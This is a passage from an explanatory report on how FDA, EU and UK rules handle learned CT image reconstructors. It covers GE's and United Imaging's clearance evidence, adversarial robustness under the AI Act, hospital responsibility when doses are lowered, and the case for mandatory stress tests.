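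For the bench tests, GE's engineers reconstructed identical raw data with both products, so the dose was the same in every comparison. They compared

- the detectability of faint objects in head and body phantoms, using a model observer;
- the strength and texture of the noise, and the contrast-to-noise ratio;
- sharpness within a slice, measured with a thin tungsten wire in water, and between slices;
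- the accuracy and uniformity of the CT numbers;
- streaks from dense objects, and artefacts from metal, patient movement and truncation, which occurs when part of the body lies outside the measured field.

The model observer gives better evidence about faint lesions than the routine measurements do, though only with simple objects in phantoms. The tests with metal, movement and truncation are the most relevant to stability, since they expose the network to structured errors that occur in hospitals. GE's summary lists these tests without giving their results.

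GE also ran a reader study with 60 existing clinical cases, each reconstructed with both products. Nine radiologists took part, three for each of three groups of body regions. The three assigned to a case viewed the two versions side by side, rated each for diagnostic quality on a five-point scale, and compared their sharpness and noise texture. In a separate evaluation, one radiologist reviewed faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and found the images to be of diagnostic quality.

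Showing the images side by side helps readers notice a feature that appears in only one of them. But the radiologists rated image quality, and GE did not report how many lesions they found or missed against an independent reference. The study was also too small to detect rare errors. If the network put a false feature into one scan in 100, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 60 cases contained one.

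The clearance covers patients of all ages, although the summary does not state how many of the 60 were children. Its indications for use do not mention lowering the dose. GE's comparisons did not cover reduced doses, at which independent liver studies later found losses of small lesions.

### Later clearances

United Imaging did claim that its Deep Recon can lower the dose needed for diagnostic CT. The FDA cleared it on 6 July 2020 for adults and for two of the company's scanner models. The main predicate was FBP on the same scanners, and the second was GE's network, which the FDA had cleared only 15 months earlier.

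The phantom tests resembled GE's and also used a model observer, but the summary lists none with metal, movement or truncation. Two radiologists rated 80 cases, each reconstructed with both Deep Recon and FBP, for noise and how faithfully the images showed structures. To support the dose claim, United Imaging compared 20 low-dose Deep Recon cases with 20 standard-dose FBP cases. A radiologist scored each image on a five-point scale, and the low-dose images scored as well or better.

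This is weak support for the claim. The two groups were separate cases, so the comparison could not reveal a lesion visible at the standard dose that vanished at the lower one. The summary also gives no figure for the dose reduction.

A more recent product, SubtleHD (CT), is not tied to a single scanner model. Such software processes images with a wider range of noise textures than a network trained for one scanner family, so evidence from each type of scanner matters more. The company's announcement, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), includes no test results.

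Neither FDA summary lists a test that used adversarial perturbations or any other search for the worst case. The companies may have run such tests, since the public summaries condense much longer submissions, but hospitals choosing between these products have no published figure for their stability.

### What the FDA's guidance asks about robustness

FDA guidance documents, draft or final, are recommendations, and manufacturers can meet the law in other ways. The agency's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software lists deliberately misleading inputs among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider, alongside poisoned training data and stolen models. But it describes these inputs as a way to make a model misclassify something, and a reconstruction model produces an image rather than a classification. The draft also sets no perturbation size, search method or pass mark.

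The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is more detailed about testing. It recommends modelling the threats to a device, having testers try to break in, and feeding the software malformed or unexpected data. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. These measures make it harder for an attacker to reach the raw data, but they do not test the reconstruction. An adversarial sinogram has the right size and plausible values, so software that rejects every malformed file could still turn it into a ruined image.

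In September 2025, the FDA also requested practical recommendations for measuring performance after a product goes on sale, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Such measurement matters for learned reconstructors because hospitals change their scan settings and patients differ from the training data.

### Would a diffusion-based reconstructor count as generative AI?

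In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The paper defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to generate "derived synthetic content", which can include images (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A device falls within the paper's scope if such a model is integral to the device's output or functionality (National Law Review, 2026). An integral model plays a critical role in the device's main functions or directly enables its output, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024).

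Read literally, this covers a diffusion-based reconstructor, whose network generates the device's output image. The 2024 paper also notes that generative products can give different outputs for the same input, as diffusion methods do, whereas older AI models are generally reproducible.

A manufacturer could argue that the image is not synthetic content because it estimates one patient's anatomy from that patient's measurements. This argument is reasonable for a scan with many angles and a moderate dose, but it weakens as the measurements become fewer or noisier and the network supplies more of the image.

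The FDA does not seem to count the learned reconstructors now on sale as generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones, although TrueFidelity had been on the market for seven years by then. The word "integral" may also exclude some products. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision but follows a fixed protocol internally. A diffusion-based reconstructor could hardly use the same argument, since its network makes the image.

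The paper's risk framework has two scales (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. A reconstructor would score low on the first scale because it produces images without recommending any action, but it could score high on the second. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Radiologists are experts, but a plausible false detail can mislead them too.

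The proposed tests suit chatbots better than CT reconstruction. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the one on robustness covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions, the order of inputs and long conversations. Repeated runs would be useful for testing diffusion methods. The list does not include the CT equivalent of a paraphrase, a slightly changed sinogram, which should produce nearly the same image.

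The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them. This trade would be risky for reconstruction because one proposed monitoring method is for clinicians to review a sample of a device's outputs. Clinicians can spot bad advice from a chatbot by reading it, but they can't tell from a reconstructed image alone that a metastasis is missing.

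### The rules now in force in the EU

Manufacturers selling in the EU must meet *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation. Diagnostic X-ray equipment is in class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes. Software that controls a device or influences its use takes that device's class, and separate software that provides information for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check manufacturers' evidence, must assess all these products.

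The regulation requires reliable and repeatable performance, protection against unauthorised access, a clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale. It does not mention adversarial examples. A notified body could ask about them when reviewing the manufacturer's risk management, but the regulation does not require it to.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples"). The article does not specify a perturbation size or a maximum error.

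The act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Noise-reduction software sold separately would qualify as a device, but a network built into a scanner would have to be a safety component to be high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to reduce risks to health or whose failure endangers health. It excludes AI that serves only purposes such as performance optimisation.

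Built-in reconstructors are probably high-risk too, because an image that hides a tumour endangers the patient. A manufacturer might argue that its reconstructor is an optimisation tool, but this would be even harder to defend if it promotes the software as a way to lower the radiation dose, since reducing radiation reduces a health risk. The courts and authorities have yet to apply the new definition.

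The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original date for AI in products such as medical devices was 2 August 2027. The current timetable is:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law took effect. |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws. |
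| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit for products whose own laws give equal protection. |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess such products to apply for designation under the AI Act. |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules, including Article 15, start to apply to AI in medical devices. |

Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation therefore remains the main law for a reconstructor. Some of the AI Act already applies, including a duty to support AI literacy among staff. The Act's rules on marking synthetic images, like the FDA's definition, raise the question of whether a reconstructed scan is synthetic.

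Article 15 may have less effect in 2028 than its wording suggests. A manufacturer that has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Retraining a network could count as a significant change, so manufacturers might hesitate to replace a network with a more stable one.

The Commission could also limit Article 15 for medical devices if it decides that their own regulation protects patients equally well. The preamble to the amending law is a reason against doing so, because it lists poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks among the risks specific to AI and describes the AI Act as a complement to product laws.

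The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which is under discussion, would revise the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly only to products in the first of the list's two parts, which still included medical devices in July 2026. Lawmakers moved machinery to the second part that month, so AI requirements will reach machinery makers through machinery law. If medical devices were moved too, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to reconstructors.

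Manufacturers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published and that the rest were still in development.

### The UK position

Great Britain has its own device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces and which does not mention adversarial examples. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In a memorandum, the UK government says it expects the EU's proposed revision to bring EU device rules broadly closer to current policy in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

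### Who is responsible when a hospital lowers the dose?

Suppose a hospital installs a learned reconstructor, finds that the images look clean, and halves the dose for liver scans. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product's design and instructions, for investigating complaints and for reporting serious injuries. In the United States it also needs a new clearance before changing the product in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the hospital and its staff chose the new dose, and the FDA regulates devices rather than doctors' decisions about individual patients.

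Hospitals have legal duties too. European radiation protection law requires them to involve medical physics experts and to test equipment before first use, at regular intervals, and after maintenance that could affect its performance. The UK's rules on medical radiation place similar duties on the employer. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Such reports are unlikely to reveal a tumour that a network has hidden, since a missed tumour usually comes to light months later and few people would suspect the reconstruction software.

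When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, hospitals will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's duties, and the original manufacturer must then tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes. Choosing a lower dose within the range the instructions allow would probably not count as a substantial modification, but going below that range might.

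In the halved-dose example, perhaps nobody has tested whether radiologists still find small lesions. GE compared its two products at identical doses, and the hospital may have relied on how the images looked. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their AI products keep working well, which is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly. Large academic centres already do much of this checking, according to Owens, but a small hospital may have no physicist with time for it.

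In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. For reconstruction, one workable division would follow what each party knows. The manufacturer could state the lowest dose and the smallest, faintest lesion for which it has shown reliable detection. A hospital that used a lower dose would then know it had to do its own tests, and an investigator could see whose evidence was missing.

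### Should regulators require stress tests?

A mandatory stress test could search for harmful perturbations, insert small lesions into scans, and vary the dose and viewing angles. The strongest reason to require one is that hardly anyone except the manufacturer has the access needed to find a network's worst weaknesses.

The 510(k) route adds to this concern. United Imaging named GE's network as a predicate, and other companies can name United Imaging's. If no company in the chain tests for instability, each new product can be judged equivalent to the last without anyone learning how stable any of them is.

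The computing time needed to attack a network does not seem prohibitive. At 0.6 seconds per reconstruction, an attack on the scale that Gandikota and colleagues used would take less than two hours for each perturbation size, plus the time for the backward passes. Three-dimensional data from a real scanner would take much longer, but a manufacturer with enough computing power to train a network also has enough to attack it.

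A practical objection to requiring robustness tests is that nobody knows what the pass mark should be. Classical methods are also vulnerable, so an absolute limit could fail products that hospitals have used safely for decades. Regulators could instead compare each product with filtered back projection (FBP) at the same perturbation size, which would fit the 510(k) route because it already compares new devices with ones on the market. That would show whether a network was unusually unstable, but not how much harm the instability causes.

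Opponents can also argue that adversarial tests address the wrong danger, since neither photon noise nor an attacker is likely to produce a worst-case perturbation in a hospital. The losses that researchers have measured in patients come from low dose, and a reader study with small lesions would detect those losses directly. Regulators try to avoid unnecessary burdens, and requiring adversarial tests could take money and attention from such studies.

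A strict limit on instability could make products worse, because a network trained to meet it might hide more real lesions. Regulators would therefore need to pair any stability requirement with a test of whether the smallest lesions that matter can be detected at the lowest dose on the label.

The case for detection tests across doses, patient sizes and scanner types is strong, because hospitals will certainly encounter those conditions. The case for adversarial tests is weaker but still reasonable if manufacturers report the results alongside those for FBP and regulators do not set a pass mark yet. Manufacturers have little incentive to search hard for weaknesses in their own products, and a short search makes a network look stable. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of independent organisations helping with benchmarks. These organisations could also run the attacks under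 a confidentiality agreement.
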